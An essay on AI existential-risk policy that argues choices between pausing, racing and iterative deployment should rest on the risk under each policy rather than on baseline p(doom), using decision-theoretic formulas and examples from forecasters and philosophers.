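# Risk under each policy, not baseline p(doom), as the basis for choosing between pausing, racing and iterative deployment

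## What p(doom) measures and what the policy options are

People who work on artificial intelligence use p(doom) as shorthand for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For years researchers shared these estimates mostly with one another, until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

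People use estimates like Hubinger's to argue about policy. Some want to stop building more capable AI for a while, some want to build it as fast as possible, and others want to release it in small steps and learn along the way. People commonly assume that a high p(doom) means we should stop and a low one means we should press on. Others think the choice depends on how likely catastrophe is under each policy, and that the overall figure often does little to settle it. To judge between these views, we first need to understand what sort of number p(doom) is.

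### A degree of belief

The probability of rolling a six is one in six, and anyone who doubts it can roll a die a few thousand times and count. Nobody can do that with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. It will arrive once or not at all. P(doom) is therefore a subjective probability: a measure of how strongly a particular person expects the event, given what that person knows. A bet is the usual way to give the idea some content. Someone whose probability for an event is 20% regards 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (With extinction nobody would be left to collect, so the bet can only be imaginary.)

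Two people can hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they have seen different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently. But each person's own probabilities must be consistent. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance must give its absence 80%. They also can't consider extinction more probable than "extinction or permanent loss of control", because the broader category includes every case of extinction.

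Published estimates of p(doom) vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%, and reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, but also that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". A more basic problem is that these people may not be guessing at the same thing.

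### One term, several events

According to Axios, some people use p(doom) to mean the probability of literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (2026) defines it as the probability that humanity will be destroyed by AI, which excludes a world where people survive but can no longer overrule AI.

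A person's p(doom) can depend on how doom is defined. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt gave 35% for a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, and about 50% for anything going catastrophically wrong in the course of AI development. The 50% includes the 35% and adds other catastrophes, such as people seizing power and then doing terrible things with it. It excludes takeovers in which the AI turns out to behave reasonably.

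Greenblatt's remarks also show that doom could be defined much more broadly. He considered a future in which humans keep control, stay broadly sane and live mostly in democracies about as good as present-day France, and guessed that it would have only 10% or 20% of the value of the best achievable future. Someone who shared Greenblatt's beliefs but defined doom as losing most of the future's potential value would count that fairly happy world as doom, and would report a p(doom) far above 50%.

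Time spans and conditions also vary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios, which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

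| Who | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | next decade | none |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | unspecified | none |
| Williams (reportedly) | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Greenblatt | 35% | takeover by misaligned AI | unspecified | none |
| Greenblatt | about 50% | any catastrophic failure during AI development, takeover included | unspecified | none |
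| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | unspecified | none |

These people cannot be ranked from calm to alarmed by their figures, because the estimates cover different periods and assume different conditions. The estimates from Hubinger, Irving and Williams all concern extinction, and one person could consistently hold all three: a little over 10% for the next ten years, about 50% over an unlimited future, and 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing. She would only have to think it very likely that governments and companies will act.

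Williams's figure, unlike the others, is a conditional risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe if governments and companies follow a stated policy (in this case, leaving things alone). Hubinger's figure is a baseline risk, an overall probability that takes into account whatever he expects people to do. The term p(doom) properly refers to the baseline risk, although speakers often switch between the two without saying so. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave a warning without a number but stated its condition explicitly. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people build it without more robust alignment than they have now.

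### Pausing, racing and deploying in steps

A policy is a course of action open to an actor such as a company, a government or a group of governments, including how well that actor is likely to carry it out. When estimating risk, a treaty that every signatory keeps is a different policy from one with the same text that half of them evade.

A pause would halt or strongly slow the development of more capable AI for a time. The best-known recent call for one is a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its supporters ranged from Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". More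 than 71,000 people have signed it, by the Future of Life Institute's count. The ban would not cover ordinary AI tools, and the organisers praise the potential of such tools in their press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

The statement sets two conditions but does not say who would enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, proposes a mechanism. States would agree to halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe applications.

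Racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible, usually to stay ahead of a rival. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the standard reason in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes him and also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd given the stakes. Bessent's argument depends on what a rival would do if the United States stopped, so someone who believed China would stop too could accept his reasoning and still favour a pause.

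Iterative deployment means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and correcting the problems that each release reveals. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls it OpenAI's long-held strategy and writes that society needs to contend with each successive level of capability, understand it and integrate it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning more fully. The company used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it thought safety meant treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. For this reason, in 2019 it at first held back GPT-2, a text generator that looks harmless now. It now sees progress as continuous. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the way to make the next one safe is to watch the current one in use and learn from it.

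The case for iterative deployment therefore depends on the assumption that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. The company also recalls that people in the field disagreed about the release of ChatGPT. Those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn, while those who expected a jump saw it as a setback for safety.

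The three policies lie on a range and overlap. Iterative deployment does not fix a speed, so a company can release its models step by step and still race. Pauses also vary in length. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to raise its standards of security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Development would continue slowly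 and in the open, so the plan combines elements of a pause and iterative deployment.

The choice of policy need not be permanent. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Altman, whose company is known for iterative deployment, also expects periods in which developers will have to work with governments and one another to solve serious safety problems before going further.

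The label "pause" can refer to different policies. Amodei has delayed a training run, and Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, as Axios noted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet in the passage Lifland objects to, Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI development as both infeasible and undesirable. To assess the risk of a pause, one has to know who pauses, for how long, and what the others do meanwhile.

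### With and without the operation

Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of dying within the year. The doctor also thinks the patient is as likely to have an operation as not. The patient's chance of dying is 10% with the operation and 30% without it. The 20% is the average of these two risks.

The 10% and the 30% are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given another. A life insurer would want the overall 20%, and a relative deciding whether to cancel a long trip might too, but the patient deciding about the operation needs the two conditional probabilities. The gap between them, 20 percentage points, is the risk difference. It equals the overall figure here only by coincidence. If the chances had been 19% and 21%, the doctor would still have said 20% overall, but the operation would hardly have been worthwhile.

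Forecasters can answer conditional questions about AI too. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked experts to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, a lower bar than extinction. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates are conditional on the pace of progress, not on a policy, so they do not yet show what a government would gain by ordering a slowdown.

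Even the right conditional risks may not be enough, because death is not the only thing at stake for the patient. The standard way to include the rest is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If she has ten good years ahead of her once she survives the year, the operation gives her an expected nine good years (90% of ten), against seven without it, and she should have it. But if the surgery would leave her so frail that she values those ten years as highly as seven healthy ones, the expected value of the operation falls to 6.3 healthy years. She can then sensibly refuse it, although it would cut her risk of dying that year from 30% to 10%.

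Greenblatt gave a much starker example of the same kind, using made-up numbers. By default, AI takeover has a 5% chance, and a future without takeover achieves 10% of the best possible value. An intervention would raise that share to 50%, but it would also raise the chance of takeover to 80%. If a takeover is worth nothing, the expected value is 9.5% of the best possible value by default and 10% with the intervention, so the far more dangerous option comes out slightly ahead. In their conversation, Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not treat this result as a reason to go ahead, and Greenblatt thought it an ugly trade. The example does show that anyone who ranks policies by risk alone is assuming that the futures without catastrophe are about equally good under each policy.

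In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. Few people in the debate would disagree with that, but it means that anyone with an opinion about AI risk has several estimates: a baseline risk, the risks under a pause, a race and iterative deployment, and some sense of what each policy would be worth if it went well. Which of these should determine the choice of policy?

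## The argument that the choice depends on risk under each policy

The argument for using the conditional risks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rational choice between policies compares their expected values.
2. The expected value of a policy depends on how probable each outcome is if people follow that policy.
3. A person's baseline risk is not the risk under any one policy, because it also depends on how likely that person thinks each policy is.
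4. So the baseline risk alone cannot rank the policies.

This conclusion means only that nobody can work out which policy a person should prefer from their p(doom) alone. Someone who accepts it can still find p(doom) worth estimating, just as the life insurer could use the patient's overall risk of dying.

People sometimes make this point by calling p(doom) irrelevant to the decision. A quantity is decision-relevant if changing it, with the other inputs fixed, can change the ranking of the options. The patient's risk of dying with the operation is decision-relevant. If the doctor raised that estimate from 10% to 35%, she should refuse the operation, because her risk without it is only 30%. Her overall risk is not decision-relevant. If a cancellation in the surgeon's schedule made the operation 90% likely instead of 50%, her overall risk would fall from 20% to 12%, but her risks with and without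 the operation would stay the same, so the operation would still be the better choice.

### A formula for two policies

With two policies and one kind of catastrophe, the comparison takes a few lines. Let L be the loss from catastrophe, meaning how much worse it would be than a future without one. Let C be the extra cost of pausing, such as medicines and wealth that arrive later and the expense of enforcement. Any unit will do as long as L and C share it. The expected loss from racing is then the risk if racing times L. The expected loss from pausing is the risk if pausing times L, plus C. A pause is better when

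(risk if racing − risk if pausing) × L > C.

The bracket contains the risk difference, and the baseline risk does not appear in the inequality. Dividing both sides by L shows that a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than C/L. Someone who thinks catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the pause would therefore favor pausing if it lowered the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

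This argument can be applied to figures from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its probability is 75% if the company develops at full speed, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Under one of the slower policies, the company puts all its computing power into safety research before it starts development, then continues to put whatever development doesn't need into safety. The probability falls to 8%, but customers get nothing for two years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value that AI services would have brought them.

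Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and does not weigh one against the other, but the formula can be used to find how bad losing control would have to be to justify the slower policy. The risk difference is 67 percentage points, and 13 divided by 67 is about 0.19. The slower policy is better if losing control of AI for good would be worse than losing about a fifth of five years' worth of AI services, which hardly anyone would deny. The 8% also assumes less productive safety research than the 75% does, so a like-for-like gap would be wider. A critic of the slower policy would have a stronger case disputing the probabilities, which rest on forecasters' judgments, or pointing out that Gan's model contains no rival who might catch up and act less carefully.

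### From 5% to 4%

Gan's gap is huge, but Lukas Gloor, who won a large Covid forecasting tournament in 2020, argued for a pause based on a much smaller one. He made the argument in June 2024 in *Lukas_Gloor's Quick takes* (2020), a thread of short notes he started in 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can.

Gloor was replying to critics who consider a pause so extreme a measure that only high confidence in ruin could justify it. He put his own baseline risk of "AI ruin", a term he did not define there, at 70%, so he could have answered that his confidence was high enough. Instead he complained that people argue too much about the size of the risk and too little about whether pausing would reduce it. Suppose the risk were only 5%, and suppose there were a robust argument that a five-year pause would bring it down to 4%. Gloor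 thought that such a pause would clearly be good. (He called the 5% a baseline, but in his example it is the risk without a pause.)

By the formula, Gloor's pause is worthwhile if it does less than a hundredth of the harm a catastrophe would. He acknowledged one harm, the preventable deaths that would occur during the five years, but still judged the pause better on net. Whether he was right depends on whose lives are included in L. If L covers only the 8 billion or so people alive now, and ruin means that they all die, then one percentage point of risk equals 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so some 300 million would die during the pause. If AI without a pause would have saved more than roughly a quarter of them, the pause would lead to more deaths than it could be expected to prevent. (Counting years of life instead of deaths would change the calculation.)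 If L also covers all the generations who would otherwise have lived, the 80 million figure becomes vastly larger, and the pause is easily justified. So Gloor's "clearly" is justified only if one cares about future generations or has modest hopes for what AI would do for medicine in five years.

The same one-point reduction would justify giving up more for a pause at Gloor's own 70%. A delay deprives people of the benefits of advanced AI only if those benefits would eventually have come. If the risk under the pause is 4%, people have a 96% chance of getting the benefits, five years late. If the risk under the pause is 69%, the chance is only 31%, and the expected loss from the delay is about a third as large. The formula leaves this out because it treats C, the loss from delay, as fixed. The level of risk therefore makes some difference to the choice, but the relevant level is the one under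 the pause, not the baseline.

Gloor also considered the side effects of a pause. Societies might find it politically hard to restart development after breakthroughs in alignment, or a country that does not share Western values might get closer to building transformative AI. He thought these worries deserved discussion, but he wanted critics to judge the best pause that advocates could realistically get, not one designed without any effort to limit the harm. That seems fair, provided that advocates compare it with an equally well-run alternative. If a pause lets a reckless rival take the lead, the probability of catastrophe under the pause goes up, so this worry is a reason to doubt the 4%, whereas difficulty in restarting mostly adds to C.

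In a reply to Gloor about timing, a forum user called titotal imagined a massive campaign to stop the release of GPT-5 because of the risk of extinction. The campaign fails, OpenAI releases the model, and nothing very bad happens. The same happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7, so by the time a truly dangerous system arrives, the idea of a pause has become a laughing stock. For this reason, titotal would not have supported the pause movement in 2024 even if the risk were 5%, an estimate titotal considered far too high, and preferred to wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger. Gloor agreed that timing was an important part of the discussion.

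So far the idea of a pause has, if anything, gained respectability, as Anthropic's own call for a pause mechanism suggests. But titotal's reasoning holds whether or not the forecast was right. Campaigning for a pause is a different policy from pausing, because a campaign may fail, and its supporters may then lose credibility they will need later. Deciding whether to campaign now requires comparing the risk if people campaign now with the risk if they wait, and Gloor's 5% and 4% are not estimates of either.

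Another user, Pat Myron, objected that many sceptics would put the risk below 5%. Gloor replied that he was describing what would follow if the risk were 5%, not giving his own estimate. His reply is correct, but the objection still has some force. A pause cannot remove more risk than there is, so for a sceptic who puts the risk without a pause at 0.5%, Gloor's reduction of one percentage point is impossible.

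### Yudkowsky's replacement question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, dislikes the term p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post that reproduces a thread he wrote on X, lists his reasons. The first is the argument above, that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given a particular action. He adds that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how the world works, that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully, and that the number functions socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

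Most of these further complaints apply to conditional risks too. A person with no practice in forecasting will estimate the risk under a treaty no better than the overall risk, and may well do worse, because she has to imagine governments behaving differently. At parties, people could also swap estimates of risk under a pause, as they now swap their p(doom). Even *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, grants that the interesting part of the conversation is why AI is or isn't likely to kill everyone, not how accurate the figures are.

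So Yudkowsky proposed asking people for a policy instead of a probability: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" A commenter who believes that nobody could ever reliably align superintelligence said the answer depends on what it takes to build the first artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people across the board. If it requires models many times larger than existing ones, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce by military treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, perhaps no policy will work. The commenter's p(doom) would presumably be high in both cases, even though a halt is essential in the first and may be useless in the second.

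Others found the question badly framed. The user 1a3orn asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy of the United Nations, a policy of American regulators, or one that somebody magically puts into the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 laboratories. 1a3orn also asked why a single policy should be sufficient, when several insufficient ones might be enough together. Someone replied that two policies combined are also a policy, which answers the second objection but not the question of whose policy Yudkowsky meant.

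A different commenter objected that prevention is not all or nothing. Some probability of extinction remains under any policy, so the commenter asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that lowers it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Someone else found this too clever, because nobody who is asked what it would take to fix a door replies that a new hinge has only a certain probability of fixing it. The response was that predicting the future is vastly harder than fixing a door. It gave the example of asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France for the next 50 years, when it would make more sense to ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how.

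The objection seems right for choosing a policy. The formula contains no threshold at which a risk counts as prevented, and every reduction has some value. If the risk is 70% without a policy and 40% with it, the policy has not prevented extinction in any ordinary sense, yet it may be the best one available. The participants also could not agree on what threshold Yudkowsky had in mind. One suggested that AI should be no more dangerous than the background risk of nuclear war, while another recalled Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution that gave a 50% chance of doom or less. A policy could easily meet one of these standards and fail the other, so the question requires a number even though it was meant to avoid one.

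One commenter in the LessWrong discussion defended the baseline, calling the probability of AI takeover a perfectly reasonable thing to ask about and saying it would be crazy never to give an overall estimate. But the commenter considered it more important to discuss timelines, meaning when powerful AI will arrive, because the probability of takeover is "downstream of the decision-relevant variables". That is, one calculates it from facts such as how hard alignment is and what people do about it, and the choice depends on those facts. The commenter found probabilities most useful in practice when they were conditional on both the facts about misalignment and the strategy for dealing with it.

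Stating a useful condition is harder than it looks. The post recommends separating p(doom) from the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter replied that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so this conditional figure could greatly exaggerate the danger of carrying on. An estimate of the risk from racing has to consider the race as it would actually run, including any safety methods developers discover along the way.

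### Testing the premises

Some people would reject any policy whose risk exceeds a set limit, rather than compare expected values. They still need to estimate the risk under each policy. Others may hold that nobody is entitled to gamble with everyone's lives without their consent, however good the odds. They can support a ban on superintelligence without estimating how much it would reduce the risk, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds, though they have no special need for p(doom) either.

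If one accepts expected value, it is hard to dispute that a policy's value depends on the probabilities of outcomes under it. But catastrophe is only one of those outcomes, and the others can change which policy is best, as in Greenblatt's imaginary intervention, which made takeover far more likely but the surviving futures much better. The phrase "if people follow that policy" is also ambiguous. A government's decision to pause might be evidence that the world is well run, apart from any effect of the pause itself, and philosophers disagree about whether someone choosing a policy should count such evidence.

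Baseline p(doom) is generally not the risk under any one policy, but for someone who is certain that companies will race, it equals the risk if they race. She still needs an estimate of the risk if they pause before she can compare the two policies.

A better defence of p(doom) is that its relevance to the decision depends on what we hold fixed as it varies. Gloor's pause takes the risk from 5% to 4%, which is a cut of one percentage point, or of a fifth. If a pause removes one point whatever the starting level, that level hardly matters. But if it always removes a fifth, someone who starts at 70% expects it to remove 14 points, and L × 14 points may exceed C even if L × 1 point does not. The starting level is strictly the risk if racing, but for people who expect the race to go on, that is close to their p(doom). They can then reasonably treat a high p(doom) as a reason for pausing, provided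 they have grounds for thinking that a pause removes more risk when the danger is greater.

The formula also has two inputs that are not probabilities, and people disagree about both. *taboo p doom*, a LessWrong post, describes two people with the same p(doom). One imagines machines that strip humans for their atoms, while the other imagines a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well, but humanity misses out on almost all of the future's potential value. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, L is enormous in the first case and could be close to zero in the second. Someone who cares mainly about the far future might think the two almost equally bad.

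Economic estimates of L can be startlingly large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who cannot halt AI but can pay to make it safe. The planner would give up 93.9% of the world's consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over and a further 10% chance 50 years later. Even with probabilities as low as LeCun's, the planner would pay at least 10% a year. Anyone who shares this planner's values would find very few pauses too expensive if they worked. Someone who expects AI to save hundreds of millions of lives soon, and who gives little weight to people not yet born, would set C much higher relative to L.

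Two people can therefore agree on every conditional risk and still choose differently. Suppose both believe that a pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If one thinks extinction would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, she should favour the pause. If the other thinks it would be only 50 times as bad, he should oppose the pause, because the reduction would have to exceed two points to justify the delay.

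## Why the baseline figure is an average over policies

The doctor's 20% was halfway between 10% and 30% because the doctor thought the patient was as likely to have the operation as not. A person's p(doom) is also an average, usually over more than two policies and with unequal weights.

To derive it, list the policies so that people will end up following exactly one of them: a race, iterative deployment or a pause, say, with a further entry for anything these leave out. If catastrophe comes, it comes under one of the policies on the list, so its overall probability is the sum of the probabilities of these separate cases. And the probability that people race and catastrophe follows is the probability that they race, times the risk if they do. With three policies on the list, this gives

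baseline risk = P(race) × risk if racing + P(iterative deployment) × risk under iterative deployment + P(pause) × risk if pausing,

where P is the probability that people follow the policy. Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. It holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, whatever they think about AI.

Suppose a forecaster gives a race a 60% chance, iterative deployment 30% and a pause 10%. She puts the risk of permanently losing control to AI at 30% in a race, 15% under iterative deployment and 5% under a pause. Her baseline risk is 18% + 4.5% + 0.5%, or 23%. Then a summit goes better than she expected, and she raises the chance of a pause to 50%, leaving 30% for a race and 20% for iterative deployment. Her baseline falls to 14.5%, although she considers each policy as dangerous as before.

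Anyone who states a baseline p(doom) is partly forecasting what governments and companies will do. An engineer who understands alignment but not US or Chinese politics might estimate the risk under each policy well and still get the baseline badly wrong.

Because the baseline is an average, at least one policy must carry a risk at or below it and at least one a risk at or above it, but the baseline doesn't show which. The forecaster thinks racing is the dangerous option. Someone who expects a pause to hand the lead to a reckless developer could arrive at the same 23% while putting the risk of pausing above that figure and the risk of racing below it.

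P(doom) is least informative about policies that people consider unlikely. If the forecaster gave a worldwide pause only a 1% chance, raising her estimate of the risk under a pause from 0% to 100% would raise her baseline by just one percentage point. This makes p(doom) less useful for judging the policies that campaigners propose, since most of those would not otherwise happen.

The risk under each policy also depends on forecasts. If the United States pauses, China may stop or carry on. Someone who thinks these equally likely, and puts the risk at 5% if China stops and 35% if it carries on, should put the risk under an American pause at 20%. An American president who uses that figure instead of the baseline still has to predict China's decision, but no longer has to predict their own.

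### Business as usual and all things considered

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, from all causes together, including AI. His estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". They would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual, with concern and spending staying where they were, but he thought such figures would mislead readers by overstating the chance of an actual catastrophe. Perhaps, he suggests, humanity was heading for a risk of two in six and will reduce it to one in six.

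Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk averages over the policies humanity might adopt. Under business as usual, his estimate would be one in three. A writer who shared all of Ord's beliefs but reported the second figure would therefore seem twice as worried as he is.

The averaging formula also shows how optimistic Ord must be about people's response. He puts the risk under business as usual at one in three. If he also gave business as usual more than an even chance of continuing, that case alone would push the total risk above his estimate of one in six, even if every alternative were perfectly safe. So he must think humanity is at least as likely as not to improve on business as usual. A reader who thinks business as usual will more likely than not continue can't consistently accept both of his figures.

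*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's warning that his estimates are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. The difference between one bullet and two is much smaller than an order of magnitude. Still, people can often judge the ratio between two risks better than the level of either. Someone might have good reasons to think that a serious effort would halve the risk without knowing whether the risk started at one in three or one in thirty.

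A third kind of figure holds the technology fixed as well. The LessWrong post about Yudkowsky recommended such an estimate, based on present techniques, to separate the question of how hard superintelligence is to handle from that of how competently humanity will handle it. A commenter objected that researchers keep inventing safety methods even under business as usual, so a figure that assumes present techniques may be much higher than one that assumes present levels of effort. The commenter also predicted that people would repeatedly confuse the two, with one person giving an estimate for present techniques and another taking it as a forecast of where the current path leads. Some people's estimates for the two questions are close, while others' are extremely far apart.

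A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista*, separated three claims: that doom is likely, that it is likely if development proceeds with modern methods, and that it is likely if modern methods produce artificial general intelligence. Someone could accept only the third. If modern methods had a 20% chance of succeeding, and success meant a 90% chance of doom, the risk from pursuing them would be 18%, assuming they would do no harm if they failed.

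The business-as-usual figure is the most useful of these for choosing a policy, because governments can choose to carry on without extra effort and can compare the risk of doing so with the risk under other policies. The figure for present techniques would be useful in this way only if someone proposed to freeze safety research while letting everything else continue.

### "Are we going to win the war?"

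Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the idea of a probability of doom "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on what people choose. They could make doom extremely unlikely or almost inevitable within decades, and could probably bring it about even without superintelligence, using nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Nielsen, a physicist, believes the risk is real and serious but has no strong opinion about its size. The term began to frustrate him when he routinely heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices could not change the result. He calls it a conceptual hazard, a concept that can lead people into mistakes just by being used. He thinks it serves mainly as marketing, because when respected people forcefully state a high or low number, others stop and wonder why.

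Because baseline p(doom) is an average over policies, the same figure can reflect different beliefs about how much the choice of policy matters. A person whose p(doom) is 50% may think that every policy carries a 50% risk, in which case fatalism about the choice is reasonable. Or she may think that a safe policy and a fatal one are equally likely to be chosen, in which case fatalism would be absurd.

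Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, disagreed with Nielsen. He argued that it is not a mistake to assign a probability to an outcome that people can affect. During a war, people ask whether their side will win, and early in a pandemic they ask whether the virus will overwhelm the country's hospitals. Both questions are sensible, although the answers depend heavily on what people do.

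Someone objected that such comparisons encourage people to imagine AI as a coin toss, when its possible outcomes differ in many ways, such as whose values end up shaping the future. Kokotajlo thought wars were the messier case, because they can end in anything from annihilation to total victory, and most often end in a settlement. He expected AI outcomes to cluster, and gave most of the probability to a complete victory for AI systems with aims unlike ours, with smaller shares for AI systems whose aims narrowly miss ours and for humans staying in charge.

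He also thought that people do harm by having too low a p(doom). Many of them feel that things will probably be fine, so they keep working on more capable AI, build up their influence and avoid conflict. He allowed that something like this might be justified if the chance of doom were 5%, but not if doom will happen unless many people recognize the danger and work very hard to prevent it.

Kokotajlo is surely right that the question about the war makes sense. A family deciding whether to leave the capital needs the answer. But a general choosing between two plans of attack needs the chance of victory under each, and would learn little from an average over the plans she might pick. The people Nielsen complains about are in a similar position to the general. Kokotajlo's argument about complacency does apply to them, since a high p(doom) can prompt an employee to look for something better to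 do. But to choose what to do instead, she has to estimate how much difference each alternative would make.

### Predicting one's own choice

Before choosing a plan, the general can work out her overall chance of winning only if she can say how likely she is to choose each plan. Some philosophers think she can't, or at least shouldn't, assign probabilities to her own choice.

In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Wolfgang Spohn (1977) argued that an adequate model of a decision must not contain any probabilities, apart from trivial ones, for the decision-maker's own acts. One of his two main reasons was that such probabilities play no part in the choice. A person considers what is likely to result from each act and how much she would like those results, then takes the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may".

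The other reason is that people's bets on their own decisions reveal what they want to do, whereas their bets on something like rain usually reveal how likely they think it is. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to order a pause, and someone offers her a ticket that pays a small sum if she does. If she prefers to pause anyway, she can buy the ticket at any price below the prize, order the pause and collect. If she prefers not to, and the prize is too small to change her mind, she won't buy the ticket at any price.

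People say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn interprets this as a prediction about circumstances, namely that it probably won't be warm enough and that nobody is likely to offer the speaker 1,000 marks to do it. The remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

Spohn then draws a consequence that bears directly on p(doom). With two policies, the averaging formula can be rearranged as

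P(race) = (baseline risk − risk if pausing) ÷ (risk if racing − risk if pausing).

If the minister puts the risk at 30% with a race and 10% with a pause, and her p(doom) is 25%, then she must think she is 75% likely to choose the race. Anyone who rejects assigning probabilities to a decision-maker's own acts must therefore also reject her overall probabilities for events that depend on those acts. Spohn argues that a model that includes such an overall probability assumes she considers the event independent of anything she does. He made this point decades before Nielsen's similar complaint about fatalism, and he was not writing about AI.

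Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion with a narrower claim. He accepts that people can coherently assign probabilities to their own options, but calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. His main argument is that a person who prefers option *a* to option *b* would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet on her choosing *a*, since she can take the bet and then choose *a*. If her probability for *a* is the rate at which she would bet on it, that probability must be 100%. But then she is certain that she won't choose *b*, so *b* is no longer a serious possibility for her. Principles of rational choice, which are supposed to rule out some of the available options, then have nothing to rule out.

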